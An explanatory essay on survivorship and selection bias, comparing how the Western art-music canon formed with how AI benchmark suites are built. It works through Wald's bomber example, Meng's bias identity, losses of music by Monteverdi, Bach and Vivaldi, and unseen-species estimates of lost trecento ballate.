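# Survivorship bias in the Western art-music canon and in AI benchmark suites

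## What are a musical canon, a benchmark suite and survivorship bias?

The canon of Western art music, the written tradition known as classical music, is the set of works that a culture considers exemplary and keeps performing, teaching and studying. A benchmark suite is a group of tests that companies and researchers report together as evidence of what an AI model can do. The canon took centuries to form, while a suite can change within a year. Both are small selections, but people use the canon to judge the musical past and a suite to judge a model's abilities. How reliable those judgments are depends on how the works or tests came to be included.

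Haydn, Mozart and Beethoven are at the center of the canon. Orchestras still perform Beethoven's symphonies two centuries after he wrote them, students analyze them in class, and critics measure later symphonies against them. In *The History of Musical Canon*, the historian William Weber argues that a canon requires critical and ideological authority as well as frequent performance. In an earlier essay, *The Eighteenth-Century Origins of the Musical Canon*, he distinguished performing old works, which he called repertory, from revering them as models of taste. In a wider sense, a repertory is all the music in use at a given time and place, so it can include a dance tune or last season's opera that belongs to no canon.

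A work can also be canonical for a few people and unknown to everyone else. Seventeenth-century composers learned their craft from the church music of Palestrina, who had died in 1594, at a time when few old works were performed regularly. Weber calls this a pedagogical canon. In eighteenth-century England, musicians both studied Corelli's concertos and played them in public, which made the concertos part of what Weber calls the performing canon.

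The musical canon is a list of admired works, not a random sample of old music. This becomes a problem when people use the list to describe what music used to be like. Gustar (2014), in *Statistics in Historical Musicology*, points out that historians have often built their accounts around the "great" works and composers, although minor and obscure ones account for the vast majority of musical activity.

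An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or questions, called items, with a scoring rule. A suite combines several benchmarks. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, published the fifth version of its Intelligence Index on October 27, 2026. The index averages nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general). The nine include a set of 70 scientific research tasks that a model carries out by entering commands at a terminal, and HLE-Diamond, which has 1,000 questions split evenly between reasoning and knowledge. At launch the top model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58, one point ahead of GPT-6 Astra.

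Artificial Analysis describes the index behind that 58 as a composite measure of capability across tasks "reflecting real-world usage today", and most readers will take the score as a grade for general ability. But on its methodology page, the firm describes the suite as primarily text-based and in English, and it tests speech, visual reasoning and other languages separately. The firm also chose how much weight to give each test. HLE-Diamond's 1,000 questions make up a tenth of the index, and so do the 40 questions of a hard science test called CritPt. If questions count equally within each test, one CritPt question affects the index as much as 25 from HLE-Diamond. That weighting may reflect a sensible view of what matters, but it can hardly reflect how often people use AI for each kind of task.

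### The aircraft that did not return

The standard example of a misleading selection comes from the Second World War. In the popular version, American officers wanted to put armor where returning bombers had the most bullet holes. Abraham Wald, a mathematician in the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, told them to armor the places with few holes, because planes hit there had not come back. Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, found very little evidence for the best parts of this story. But W. Allen Wallis, a witness whose memoir is the main account of the group, supported its outline. He later wrote that the military was inclined to protect the parts with the most hits, and that Wald assumed hits fell evenly over the plane.

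Wald's memoranda are dry and mathematical. The Center for Naval Analyses reprinted them as *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (1980). Casselman writes that Wald gave the military no advice. This is nearly right, but Wald ends one memorandum by noting that such results can guide where to place armor.

One of Wald's invented examples shows the method. Of 400 planes on a mission, 359 return, 240 of them untouched. Assume that only enemy fire brings planes down. Then 160 planes took hits, and 119 of those came back: 68 with one hit, 29 with two, 12 with three and 10 with four. Now suppose that a plane has the same chance, q, of surviving each hit. The 68 planes are then a fraction q of all those that took one hit, the 29 are a fraction q² of those that took two, and so on. Dividing by these fractions restores the missing planes, and the restored total has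 to come to 160:

68/q + 29/q² + 12/q³ + 10/q⁴ = 160

The solution is about 0.85, so an average hit has a 15% chance of downing the plane. To find the weak spots, Wald divided each part's share of the hits on returning planes by its share of the area exposed to the enemy, then multiplied by 0.85 to get the plane's chance of surviving a hit there. For the engines, this is 0.193/0.269 × 0.85, or 61%.

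| Part | Share of exposed area | Share of hits on returning planes | Chance that one hit downs the plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engines | 27% | 19% | 39% |
| Fuselage | 35% | 39% | 5% |
| Fuel system | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Other parts | 23% | 27% | 2% |

Survivorship bias is the error that arises when only the cases that lasted through some process can be seen. An officer counting holes on planes that returned from combat would have found twice as many in the fuselage as in the engines and armored the wrong part.

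The middle column alone could not have given the answer. Wald imagined a plane with two areas, where every hit on the returning planes is in the same one. The enemy may never hit the other area, or every hit there may be fatal. The returning planes look the same in both cases, so Wald needed evidence from outside the sample about where bullets land on planes in general. He suggested getting it from the known spread of the guns, or by firing dummy bullets and recording the hits. Historians of music and designers of benchmarks need equivalent evidence, though an experiment like the dummy-bullet test is much harder to run for sixteenth-century music.

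### Surviving, being easy to obtain, being judged worthy

The memoranda were themselves nearly lost. When the Statistical Research Group closed its office in 1946, Wallis kept a box of loose papers, which he found again around 1980 while moving house. He took it to Phil DePoy at the Center for Naval Analyses. By DePoy's account, which Casselman quotes, he read everything, decided most of it was not worth preserving, and saved only the package by Wald. The whole box had survived until then, so Wald's papers outlasted the rest because of one reader's judgement.

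Survival and judgement bias a sample in different ways, but they are easy to confuse when only the result is visible. Lost things usually cannot be recovered, and the bias depends on whether the cause of their loss was related to the feature under study. A library fire destroys good and bad music alike, but only music that the library had collected. Judgement is selective on purpose. A critic can rightly pick out the finest symphonies of a decade even if they are unlike the rest, but it is a mistake to then use them to describe the decade.

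Things also get into samples because they are easy to obtain, which statisticians call convenience sampling. De Clercq (2025), in *What Does a Corpus of Music Represent?*, gives the example of a factory manager who checks products only from the day shift to avoid coming in at night. If the night shift does worse work, the manager's figures will look too good, but the night shift's products still exist and can be inspected. Convenience is therefore the easiest of these problems to fix, at least in principle.

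All these cases are examples of selection bias, which arises when the chance of being included depends on the thing being measured. A canonical symphony has usually passed every kind of filter: somebody wrote it down, the paper lasted, an editor could get a copy, and critics admired it. A benchmark item has a shorter history, but it too had to be available, seem like a good test to a designer, and stay in use.

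### A sample of what?

A sample can be biased only relative to a target population, which is everything the sample is supposed to represent. For popular music, de Clercq describes two candidates. In "music as heard", a song counts once each time somebody listens to it, so hits dominate. In "music as produced", every recorded song counts once, so a hit weighs no more than a forgotten album track. A list of hits could be a fair sample of music as heard but a very poor sample of music as produced. The same choice exists for older music, since the works that an audience in 1780 heard most often and the works that composers wrote in 1780 are different populations.

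The sampling frame is the list from which researchers draw a sample. To study music as produced, de Clercq suggests sampling at random from a record label's entire catalog, including the flops. The catalog is then the frame, and even a perfectly random draw cannot select music that is missing from it.

The target population for AI benchmarks is often vague. The phrase "real-world usage today" suggests the tasks that people currently bring to models. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026), which compared 72,342 benchmark tasks with 1,016 occupations, used the whole US labor market as its reference population. These two populations could differ a great deal. People tend to stop giving a model the jobs it does badly, so current usage is already filtered by something like survivorship bias.

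### The size and direction of the error

A short formula connects all of this. Let y be the quantity of interest, for example 1 if a model succeeds at a task and 0 if it fails, or 1 for a sacred piece of music and 0 for a secular one. Let s be the chance that a given task or piece gets selected. Write E for the average over the target population, and Cov for the covariance, which is positive when high values of s tend to go with high values of y and negative when they tend to go with low ones. Then:

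selected average − true average = Cov(s, y) / E[s]

The identity holds because each case contributes to the selected average in proportion to its chance of being selected, which makes that average E[sy]/E[s]. Subtracting the true average, E[y], gives (E[sy] − E[s]E[y])/E[s], whose numerator is by definition the covariance of s and y. *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) uses a version in which s is 1 for cases that were selected and 0 for the rest. In that form the identity is exact arithmetic and requires no assumption about randomness. When s is a chance, the identity gives the gap to expect between the two averages in a large selection.

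Selection does not bias an average when s and y are uncorrelated. For example, if nine-tenths of a century's music were lost, the share of sacred pieces among the surviving works would still be close to the original share, as long as sacred and secular pieces were equally likely to be lost.

In a made-up case where the correlation is strong, well-specified tasks, with clear instructions and a clear test of success, are 20% of all work, and a model succeeds on 80% of them. Loosely specified tasks are the other 80%, and the model succeeds on 30% of them. Its true success rate is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 30% = 40%. If a benchmark reverses the proportions, so that 80% of its items are well specified, the model scores 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30% = 70%. That score is 30 points too high, even if every item is sound and every answer is marked correctly.

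The formula gives the same 30 points. For the proportions to reverse, a well-specified task must be 16 times as likely to enter the benchmark as a loosely specified one, for example 16% versus 1%. Then E[s] is 0.04, the covariance is 0.012, and 0.012/0.04 is 0.30. If the model had succeeded on 40% of both kinds of task, the same lopsided benchmark would have given the correct figure, 40%.

Doubling both chances doubles the number of items but doesn't change the gap. A bigger suite built the same way is more convincing but no more accurate. Meng quantified this using a survey from the 2016 US presidential election, estimating the correlation between being a Trump voter and reporting it at about −0.005. Even a correlation that small would make 2.3 million responses no more accurate than a simple random sample of about 400 people. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) notes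 that the identity holds for both random and non-random samples. However, random sampling keeps the correlation close to zero, while self-selection doesn't guarantee this.

Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), in *Big data, big problems*, object that Meng's framework suits only the estimation of a population figure and does not account for measurement error. Meng had already accepted much of this, writing that his formula applies only where the recorded values can be trusted, and that a dataset can be excellent for one purpose and useless for another. The objection still matters for benchmarks. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) argues that a survey that gets the overall vaccination rate wrong may still show relative patterns correctly. Similarly, a suite that overstates every model's success rate by 30 points would still rank the models in the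 right order, though real suites may not err so evenly.

Selection can make an estimate too high or too low, so knowing that a sample was selected isn't enough to tell the direction of the error. De Clercq compared the best-selling artists of 2023 with a random draw from the top 10,000 in each genre, leaving out the 200 biggest sellers. Women's share was lower among the best sellers in rock (6.5% of the top 100, compared with 17.5% of the random draw) but higher in pop (64% of the top 25, compared with 34.3%).

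Selection could also bias AI benchmarks in either direction. If models do best on the tasks that are easiest to collect and score, suites overstate the models' ability. If designers remove items once models can solve them, as Artificial Analysis did when it removed saturated questions from one of its tests, suites understate it. Whether a suite is biased, and in which direction, therefore depends on how a task's inclusion correlates with AI success at it.

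## How did music enter the surviving record, and how did it drop out?

For a piece of fourteenth-century music to reach a modern library, people had to perform it, write it down, copy it (or, from about 1500, print it), and keep a copy for hundreds of years. Music dropped out at every stage. In *Tipping the Iceberg* (2009), the musicologist Michael Scott Cuthbert complains that his colleagues tend to lump together three kinds of missing music. Some music was never written down, because performers improvised it or learned it by ear. Some manuscripts are lost, and historians know of them only from library records, scraps, or gaps in the family trees they draw for surviving copies. Finally, some pieces were written down, but every copy is lost.

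A piece can survive the loss of a manuscript that contained it. The index of one lost French collection lists 114 works, most of which survive in other manuscripts.

Losses bias the record only when they depend on something like a piece's genre, purpose, region or status. The record would be biased, for example, if people wrote down songs but not dances, or kept handsome books and cut up plain ones.

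### Music that nobody wrote down

Simone de' Prodenzani, an Italian poet who lived from about 1355 to 1440, wrote sonnets listing the music at splendid evenings. In the collection *Il Saporetto* he names 84 works or genres. By Cuthbert's count, 59 seem to be individual songs or motets, and most of those survive. Another 14 are dances or pairs of dances, with titles such as "La picchina" and "La casa bassa". Musicians didn't normally notate dances, so Cuthbert thinks these were probably never written down, rather than written down and later lost.

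A few instrumental dances survive in a manuscript now in London, each written as a single melodic line. Historians rely on them heavily because so little else of the kind exists. *Rewriting the Historical Trecento*, the opening chapter of Cuthbert's doctoral thesis, raises doubts about whether they resemble the dances that were never written down. The doubts are reasonable, since players who knew a tune by heart did not need a copy, and a dance that somebody wrote down may have been unusual. French dance songs pose a similar problem. Leach (2025), in *Understanding Marty's tune*, studies a thirteenth-century example of a type that scribes rarely notated. Its words survive in two sources, but only one includes the music.

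Notation also left out parts of the music it did record. *Nicolay solemnia*, a simple church piece for two voices, appears in an Italian manuscript from around 1400 with its pitches but no rhythms. A Swiss manuscript from the middle of the fifteenth century gives the same piece in a regular short-long pattern. We can't tell from the earlier manuscript whether singers had used that rhythm all along or whether it was a later fashion.

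A mass movement by the composer Zachara has a plain top part in one source and a heavily syncopated one in another. The musicologist Anne Stone argues that the two versions may have sounded the same, because the complicated notation may record how singers naturally performed the plain version. Measurements of old music's complexity based on its notation could therefore reflect scribes' habits rather than how the music sounded.

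### Lost songbooks of the trouvères

The trouvères were poet-composers who wrote songs in Old French in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. The earliest surviving songbooks with music date from several decades after the first performances of the trouvères' melodies. *In Search of Lost Trouvère Sources and Melodies* (Bleisch, 2025) describes a broad consensus that many trouvères could not have notated their own tunes. Paid performers learned the songs and made them popular, and scribes collected them later. Those first collections are lost, and the surviving books are copies that scribes made from them with help from what they already knew.

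Bleisch looks for traces of the lost models in the copyists' mistakes. A text scribe normally wrote the words first and left space for the staves, and a second person added the notes. In one late-thirteenth-century songbook in Paris, the text scribe started a new page in the middle of a song and wrote three lines with no room for music, then noticed the problem and copied the same words again lower down. A scribe copying from a model with music was unlikely to forget the staves, so Bleisch thinks the model had only words. He admits that a distracted scribe could have made the same mistake.

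Elsewhere in that book, a song has empty staves until the second word of its fifth line, where the melody begins. Bleisch's explanation is that the notator was copying from a damaged or incomplete model and left out whatever was missing. A notator working from memory would probably have known the opening, which usually repeats in this kind of song, and one willing to invent tunes would have filled the gap. The empty staves are therefore fairly good evidence that written melodies once existed and then disappeared. They also suggest that the notator didn't invent the melody that follows, even though it differs from the one in all other copies of the song. Earlier scholars suspected scribes of making up such tunes.

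Melodies were less likely than their words to be copied into a songbook. Adding the music required a second specialist and often a second source to copy from, and projects ran out of time. One songbook has staves throughout but no notes. This loss is at least visible, because the words show which melodies are missing.

Whole songbooks also disappeared. A fire at Thomas Johnes's library at Hafod, in Wales, destroyed one in 1807, but the music historian John Stafford Smith had borrowed it earlier and transcribed eleven of its songs. *Newly-Discovered Addenda to the Trouvère Repertoire* (Tischler, 2000) reports another, from the late thirteenth century, that is known from a flyleaf. Bleisch mentions a collection of Philippe de Navarre's works, known from his memoirs, that may never have contained music.

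Even an accident such as a fire can skew the record if a repertory is kept in one place. Nearly all the surviving polyphony (music in several independent parts) from medieval Cyprus is in a single manuscript in a Turin library. Cuthbert points out that nobody could have predicted this repertory from the other French sources. In 1904 a fire destroyed thousands of the library's books. If a fire had destroyed the Cypriot manuscript a century or two earlier, before anyone had studied it, historians might not know what had been lost.

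### Cut up for their parchment

*Trecento Fragments and Polyphony Beyond the Codex* (Cuthbert, 2006) shows that most surviving sources of Italian polyphony from 1330 to 1420 are fragments. ("Trecento" is the Italian name for the fourteenth century, and a codex is a bound manuscript book.) Music books went out of date, but their parchment stayed strong, so people took the books apart and reused the leaves in three main ways.

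Binders used some leaves as flyleaves or pasted them inside the covers of other books. These leaves often survived in the best condition. If the new book was about the same size as the old one, a leaf might lose only its margins, though these often held page numbers and composers' names. Binders folded other leaves and trimmed them severely to stiffen the covers. Scholars find these mainly when a binding falls apart, so music may remain hidden in collections kept in good repair. Notaries also wrapped their documents in old parchment. The outside of a wrapper usually suffered more damage than the inside, and a fold across the page could wipe out a line of music.

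Cuthbert argues that the fragments come from substantial books. If one leaf survives at random from a book of 200 numbered leaves, its number will on average be about 100, half the length of the book. Cuthbert took the highest surviving leaf number from each of 13 fragmentary manuscripts. The numbers run from 19 to 233 and average 99, which implies an average original length of 198 leaves. By comparison, five large Florentine manuscripts average 171 leaves. The method overestimates a book's length if many leaves survive, because the highest number then lies well past the middle, so Cuthbert applies it only to books with few leaves left.

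Within a book, the destruction looks close to random, since Cuthbert finds no sign that people consistently tore leaves from the front or the back. Their choice of which books to dismember seems less random. The Squarcialupi codex, the most famous of the Italian collections, is a large and beautifully decorated book of songs, which is probably why nobody used it to wrap legal papers. The few big codices that survived are mostly secular, backward-looking anthologies, and most come from Florence or its surroundings.

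Historians then made the imbalance worse by studying the codices first. The field's early twentieth-century founders worked from manuscripts that exaggerated the importance of Florence and secular song. *Rewriting the Historical Trecento* lists 47 Italian sources, or groups of sources, of sacred polyphony with notated rhythm. Kurt von Fischer knew only about a quarter of them when he published a landmark study of the repertory in 1956. The standard English-language music encyclopedia later divided its account of early Italian art music into plainchant, early secular music and the Renaissance, which left hardly any room for fourteenth-century polyphonic masses.

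Much of this is convenience bias, and Cuthbert corrected it by putting the fragments at the center of his study. With the fragments included, more cities turn out to have produced sophisticated polyphony, and there is much more church music. At least 15 sources mix French and Italian pieces, so the fifteenth-century Italian taste for French song looks like a continuation of older practice rather than a break.

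Even so, the fragments can't fully make up for the loss of sacred pieces. Of 23 sources found in the quarter century after 1984, twelve contained unknown works in Latin, while only two contained unknown madrigals, a type of Italian song. If new finds keep containing familiar madrigals but unfamiliar church music, a larger share of the church music is probably still missing. Cuthbert concludes that sacred pieces survived at a lower rate than secular ones. This difference between genres makes fourteenth-century Italy look more secular than it was.

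Sometimes people reused a whole book. At the church of San Lorenzo in Florence, somebody scraped the music off a large parchment songbook to reuse the pages. Andreas Janke and John Nádas used multispectral images to distinguish 216 pieces under the later writing. They include songs by Giovanni Mazzuoli, for whom the makers of the Squarcialupi codex had set aside pages that they never filled. In *Melodic Searching and the Anonymous Unica of San Lorenzo 2211*, Cuthbert (2020) searched a database of known works for interval patterns that matched the 47 pieces nobody could identify. He found no new matches and concluded that nearly all of them exist nowhere else. Without this book, a burst of late Italian songwriting would be almost unknown.

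### Why only the lament survives from *L'Arianna*

Printing made many copies of a piece, so the music could survive the loss of any one of them. But printers needed buyers, and few people could use an opera score at home.

Claudio Monteverdi's opera *L'Arianna* premiered in Mantua on May 28, 1608, as part of the celebrations for a Gonzaga wedding. In its most famous scene, Ariadne sings a lament after Theseus abandons her on an island. A court chronicler reported that every lady in the audience shed at least a small tear. The complete text survives in eight printed editions, including a Croatian translation, but the lament is the only music that survives.

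The lament from Monteverdi's opera *Arianna* needed only a singer and one accompanist, and by 1650, according to one writer of the time, every house with a harpsichord or a theorbo (a long-necked lute) had a copy. Matsumoto, in *Realising Arianna*, lists four manuscripts and two prints of the solo version. Both prints date from 1623, and Matsumoto thinks Monteverdi supervised neither. One omits his name, and the other is full of obvious errors, perhaps because its publishers were hurrying to compete with the first. Monteverdi also published an arrangement for five voices in 1614 and a sacred version, with Latin words for the Virgin Mary, in 1641.

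The full score had far fewer chances to survive. When Francesco de' Medici asked for a copy at the end of 1613, a score reached Florence so quickly that Matsumoto believes Mantua sent its original and only one. In 1620 Monteverdi, by then in Venice, was arranging a new copy for a revival in Mantua that never took place. A revised version was staged in Venice in 1640, but its music is also lost. Demand mattered as well as luck, because an opera house needed a score only while it was staging the work, whereas amateurs wanted the lament for decades. *L'Orfeo*, Monteverdi's first opera, was helped by a complete printed edition in 1609. It is one of three of his operas that survive with their music, and the music of seven others is almost entirely lost.

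The surviving excerpt, a lament, is a poor sample of the opera. In the full opera, a chorus of fishermen comments between sections of the lament, and the story ends happily when the god Bacchus arrives. The opera was entertainment for a wedding, which would be hard to guess from the lament alone.

Even the lament is incomplete. An ambassador who heard the premiere wrote that "viole et violini", bowed strings of various sizes, accompanied Ariadne. The surviving solo copies give at most a vocal line and a bass, and modern performers usually fill in chords on a theorbo. Matsumoto argues that this reflects a later practice, and that in Monteverdi's original a group of viols played a richer accompaniment. Although the lament was widely copied, its string parts were lost because the copyists wrote down what people needed at home.

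### Bach's heirs

When Johann Sebastian Bach died in 1750, most of his church music was still in manuscript. His family divided the manuscripts, and their survival then depended on what each heir did with them.

Bach's first biographer, Johann Nikolaus Forkel, wrote in 1802 that the eldest son, Wilhelm Friedemann, received the largest share of the cantatas because he could use them in his post as a church musician in Halle. Friedemann later left that post, ran short of money and sold his manuscripts bit by bit. His brother Carl Philipp Emanuel kept most of his share together, and much of it eventually reached the royal library in Berlin. Bach's widow, Anna Magdalena, passed a set of performing parts to St. Thomas's School in Leipzig, where Bach had taught.

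The obituary that Bach's son Emanuel helped write credits Bach with five yearly cycles of church cantatas. About 200 cantatas survive, roughly enough for three cycles, and scholars dispute whether he completed the other two. Much of the cycle he began in 1724 survives because its scores and parts went to different heirs. When his son Friedemann sold a score, the parts often remained in Leipzig. The words of the *St. Mark Passion* of 1731 survive in print, but nobody has found the music.

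Much of the loss of Bach's cantatas was accidental, since one son's debts had nothing to do with the quality or style of the cantatas he owned. But the family had split the music partly by cycle, so the losses came in blocks, and the surviving cantatas give a much fuller view of Bach's first few years in Leipzig than of the later ones. His music also had advantages that most church music of the time lacked, including sons who were professional musicians and could use it and, in Emanuel's case, carefully preserve it.

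### Vivaldi in Turin

After Antonio Vivaldi died in 1741, his own collection of manuscripts passed through a series of Venetian collectors to Count Giacomo Durazzo, whose family kept it. In the 1890s two Durazzo brothers divided the collection. One half ended up at a Salesian school in Piedmont, which decided to sell it in 1926 and asked the national library in Turin for a valuation. Alberto Gentili, a music historian at the university, recognized the manuscripts as Vivaldi's. The library couldn't afford them, so a stockbroker, Roberto Foà, bought them for it in memory of his infant son.

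Gentili saw from gaps in the numbering that other volumes were missing, and researchers traced them to another member of the Durazzo family in Genoa. Filippo Giordano, a textile manufacturer who had also lost a young son, paid for that half of the collection in 1930. The reunited collection contains nearly 300 concertos, more than a dozen operas and a large amount of sacred music, including the *Gloria* that is now one of Vivaldi's best-known works.

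Until then, musicians had known Vivaldi mainly through his concertos. Publishers in Amsterdam had printed dozens of them, and Bach had arranged several for keyboard. His operas and church music had stayed in manuscript. The printed record was therefore strongly biased toward one genre, and it made a prolific composer for the stage and the church look like a specialist in instrumental music. Yet the rest of his music had survived in private hands. The publishers' selection and two centuries of poor access had caused the bias, and in Vivaldi's case a purchase could correct much of it.

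Vivaldi and his father staged Giovanni Alberto Ristori's opera *Orlando furioso* with great success in 1713. Vivaldi wrote a new version the next year and kept a few of Ristori's pieces in it. Those pieces, preserved among Vivaldi's papers, are all that survives of Ristori's score.

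## How much written music was lost, and how can anyone know?

In *Tipping the Iceberg*, Cuthbert says he thinks that between half and three-quarters of the written Italian polyphony of about 1380 to 1420 still exists. Music historians often describe what survives from the Middle Ages and Renaissance as the tip of an iceberg, and he argues that this is wrong for the Italian polyphony of those years. His estimate excludes music that was never written down, such as dances that players knew by heart.

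Some lost pieces are known because their titles appear in poems and indexes. How many copies survive of each remaining piece also gives a clue to how many pieces have no copies left.

### Songs that people mentioned

Prodenzani's sonnets about musical evenings name 59 songs and motets. The musicologist John Nádas matched 40 of them with surviving pieces and considered three others possible matches, which leaves 16 missing. Excluding the three doubtful cases, 71% survive. Cuthbert questions four more of the matches, and dropping those lowers the figure to 65%.

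Another poet, Franco Sacchetti, kept a record of which of his poems composers had set to music. Only 12 of the 34 settings survive, or 35%. The later settings survived at a higher rate, with six of the 11 from 1365 onward still known. Sacchetti composed two of the five missing ones himself, and those two may never have entered a music book. Leaving them out gives six out of nine, or 67%, though with so few songs, one more loss would lower the figure by 11 points.

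The result is similar for the lost French collection, whose index lists 114 works. Between 74 and 78 of them, or 65% to 68%, survive elsewhere.

These figures agree well, but the lists favor popular music. A song that scribes copied into twenty books was more likely than one they copied once to be in the lost French book, and also more likely to survive. Prodenzani presumably named songs that his readers would recognize. Sacchetti's list has less of this problem because he recorded settings of his poems whether or not they caught on. It also gives the lowest figure, although partly because few music books survive from the earlier years it covers.

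### Estimating the missing from the rare

In the early 1940s, the naturalist Alexander Corbet came home from two years of trapping butterflies in Malaya and asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species he could expect to find if he went back. The answer depends largely on the rare species in his catch. Catching a species only once takes luck, so the more such species Corbet had, the more equally rare ones he had probably missed. Unseen-species models use this reasoning to estimate how many species were missed.

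Bradley Efron and Ronald Thisted applied this method to Shakespeare's vocabulary, treating each word as a species. According to *The Statistical Compass* (2026), Shakespeare's known works contain 31,534 different words, of which 14,376 appear once and 4,343 appear twice. For music, each work is a species and each source that contains it is a sighting.

The simplest of these models is Chao1, named after the statistician Anne Chao. If f1 is the number of works found in exactly one source and f2 the number found in exactly two, then:

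lost works = f1² / (2 × f2)

For Shakespeare, this gives about 23,800 words that he knew but never used in the surviving works.

To see where the formula comes from, suppose that a repertory once had N works, that all of them were equally likely to leave copies, and that an average of λ copies of each survive. If copies survive independently of one another, their number follows what statisticians call a Poisson distribution. We can then expect Ne^−λ works to have no surviving copy, Nλe^−λ to have one, and N(λ²/2)e^−λ to have two. Putting the last two into the formula gives:

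(Nλe^−λ)² / (Nλ²e^−λ) = Ne^−λ

This is exactly the number of works with no copy. We can calculate it from the number of works with one copy and the number with two, without knowing N or λ.

Real works were not equally popular. If 100 popular songs leave an average of two copies each, and 100 obscure ones leave an average of 0.2, about 14 of the popular songs and 82 of the obscure ones will disappear, or 95 in all after rounding. Among the survivors, about 43 songs are in one source and 29 in two, so the Chao1 estimate of the loss is only 33. Nearly all the songs with two copies are popular ones, which makes the whole repertory look better preserved than it is.

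Unequal popularity always pushes the estimate downward. *Convergence of Chao Unseen Species Estimator* gives a short proof using the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. However much the works vary in popularity, the expected number of lost works is at least the square of the expected number found once, divided by twice the expected number found twice. Chao1 therefore estimates a minimum. As Kestemont, Karsdorp and colleagues (2022) explain in *Forgotten Books*, it comes close to the true number when the lost works and the works found once had, on average, the same chance of turning up.

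### The missing ballate

Most of the surviving Italian songs from these decades are ballate (singular ballata), a type of song with a refrain. Cuthbert counted 409 of them in about 730 copies. Of the 409, 242 are in one source, 83 in two, 47 in three, and 37 in four or more. He applied three models to these counts.

The first, by Efron and Thisted, answers Corbet's question. If scholars found as many copies again as they already have, how many new ballate would be among them? The formula alternately adds and subtracts the number of ballate with one copy, two copies and so on:

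242 − 83 + 47 − 17 + 9 − 7 + 3 − 1 = 193

The second, by Shahar Boneh, Arnon Boneh and R. J. Caron, estimates the total number lost. It treats the number of surviving copies of each ballata as the average number that such a piece leaves. A piece that leaves one copy on average has a 37% chance of leaving none, and a piece that leaves two on average has a 14% chance. Adding up these chances for all 409 ballate gives an estimate of 103 lost pieces, and a correction for pieces that nobody has seen raises this to 118.

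Cuthbert devised the third model himself. He assumes that scribes chose at random from all the ballate in existence. If n ballate existed and a book contains k of them, the chance that it lacks a particular one is 1 − k/n. Multiplying these chances for all the surviving books gives the chance that a ballata is in none of them. A computer then tries different values of n until the expected number of survivors matches the actual 409, which gives an estimate of 98 lost ballate.

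By these last two estimates, 78% or 81% of ballate survive. Cuthbert did not use Chao1, but his counts are all it needs:

242² / (2 × 83) = 58,564 / 166 ≈ 353

By this calculation, there were at least 762 ballate, and at most about 54% survive. A method that gives a minimum thus puts the loss at three times the other estimates or more. The same calculation for the other types of music in Cuthbert's count also gives much higher losses:

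| Type of music | Surviving | Lost (Boneh, Boneh and Caron) | Lost (equal popularity) | Lost (Chao1 minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballate | 409 | 118 | 98 | 353 |
| Madrigals | 166 | 39 | 10 | 83 |
| Cacce (songs in canon, often about hunting) | 27 | 7 | 4 | 14 |
| Liturgical pieces | 112 | 37 | 78 | 241 |
| Other Latin works | 47 | 16 | 58 | 81 |
| Total | 761 | 217 | 248 | 772 |

Overall survival is 78% by the second model, 75% by Cuthbert's own, and at most 50% by Chao1.

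### Why the estimates disagree

The two low estimates for ballate are hard to reconcile with the first model. If only 98 or 118 ballate are missing, no number of new manuscripts could contain 193 new ones. Cuthbert compares the three results and concludes that none suggests a vast lost repertory, which is fair despite their disagreement about the ballate.

The models differ mainly in how they handle songs that scribes seldom copied, which the second model barely accounts for. A song that left a tenth of a copy on average would usually disappear, but if one copy happened to survive, the model would treat it as a song that leaves one copy on average. Even if each of the 409 ballate were in only one source, the model would still put survival at about 71%. Its survival rates of 75% to 81% for the five types of music are therefore weak evidence that little is missing.

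Cuthbert's model has a similar weakness, because it assumes that there were no obscure songs. To test this assumption, he ran 10,000 simulations that distributed the liturgical pieces at random among imaginary manuscripts of the same sizes as the real ones. On average, about 71 pieces ended up in one source and 30 in two, whereas the real numbers are 85 and 15. A piece reached six sources in only about 3% of the simulations, yet four real pieces are in six or seven, all of them by Zachara. Cuthbert reasonably concludes that Zachara's pieces were popular. But if some pieces were more popular than others, a model that assumes equal popularity will tend to underestimate the losses.

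Chao1 allows for any differences in popularity, but it can overestimate losses if some works were bound to end up with a single copy. In *A modification of Chao's lower bound estimator in the case of one-inflation*, Böhning, Kaskasamkul and van der Heijden (2018) simulated 500 ordinary cases and added 500 that could be seen only once. The true number of unseen cases was 186, but Chao1 estimated more than 2,400.

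Some ballate may be like those extra cases. A composer might have entered a song in one book and never let it circulate. Misidentified copies have the same effect because they look like unique pieces. Oliver Huck, for example, found that a supposedly unique work in a Seville manuscript was another copy of the madrigal *La bella stella*.

Böhning and colleagues propose a formula that ignores the observed number of works found once and instead estimates it from the numbers found twice and three times. For the ballate, 83 in two sources and 47 in three imply at least 98 in one source. Using 98 in Chao1 instead of the observed 242 gives an estimate of only 58 lost ballate. This would still be a minimum if the other 144 single-copy ballate were all special cases. But a large number of ordinary, rarely copied songs would produce the same surplus, and it is impossible to tell from the counts alone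 which explanation is right.

The lists of named works can't decide between Cuthbert's estimates and Chao1's either, although their survival rates of about two-thirds look closer to Cuthbert's. Of the roughly 730 surviving copies of ballate, 242 are the only copy of their piece. The other two-thirds are copies of pieces that also survive elsewhere. About two-thirds of the pieces in a lost manuscript of the same kind would therefore probably survive elsewhere, even if only half of all ballate survived. The French index matches that proportion almost exactly.

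### Testing the estimates on other sources

Cuthbert also tested his model by leaving out some of the sources and predicting how many new pieces they would add. It predicted six madrigals, and there were seven. It predicted 18 liturgical pieces, and there were 21. The model did worse on ballate. Starting from 357, it predicted about 28 new ones, for a total of about 385, but there were 52, for a total of 409. Cuthbert allows that 20% to 30% more ballate may be missing than he estimated. If his estimate is too low by the same proportion as the test prediction, about 180 are lost.

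He had also kept manuscripts found since 2004 out of his calculations to compare them with his predictions. He expected new sources to contain mostly familiar secular pieces and unfamiliar sacred ones. In one set of fragments from Perugia, all the madrigals were already known, while all the mass movements and most of the motets were new. A fragment in Siena had five Latin works, two of them unknown. Single mass movements were found in London and at Harvard, and one of the two was new. The main exception was a fragment near Florence with an unknown madrigal.

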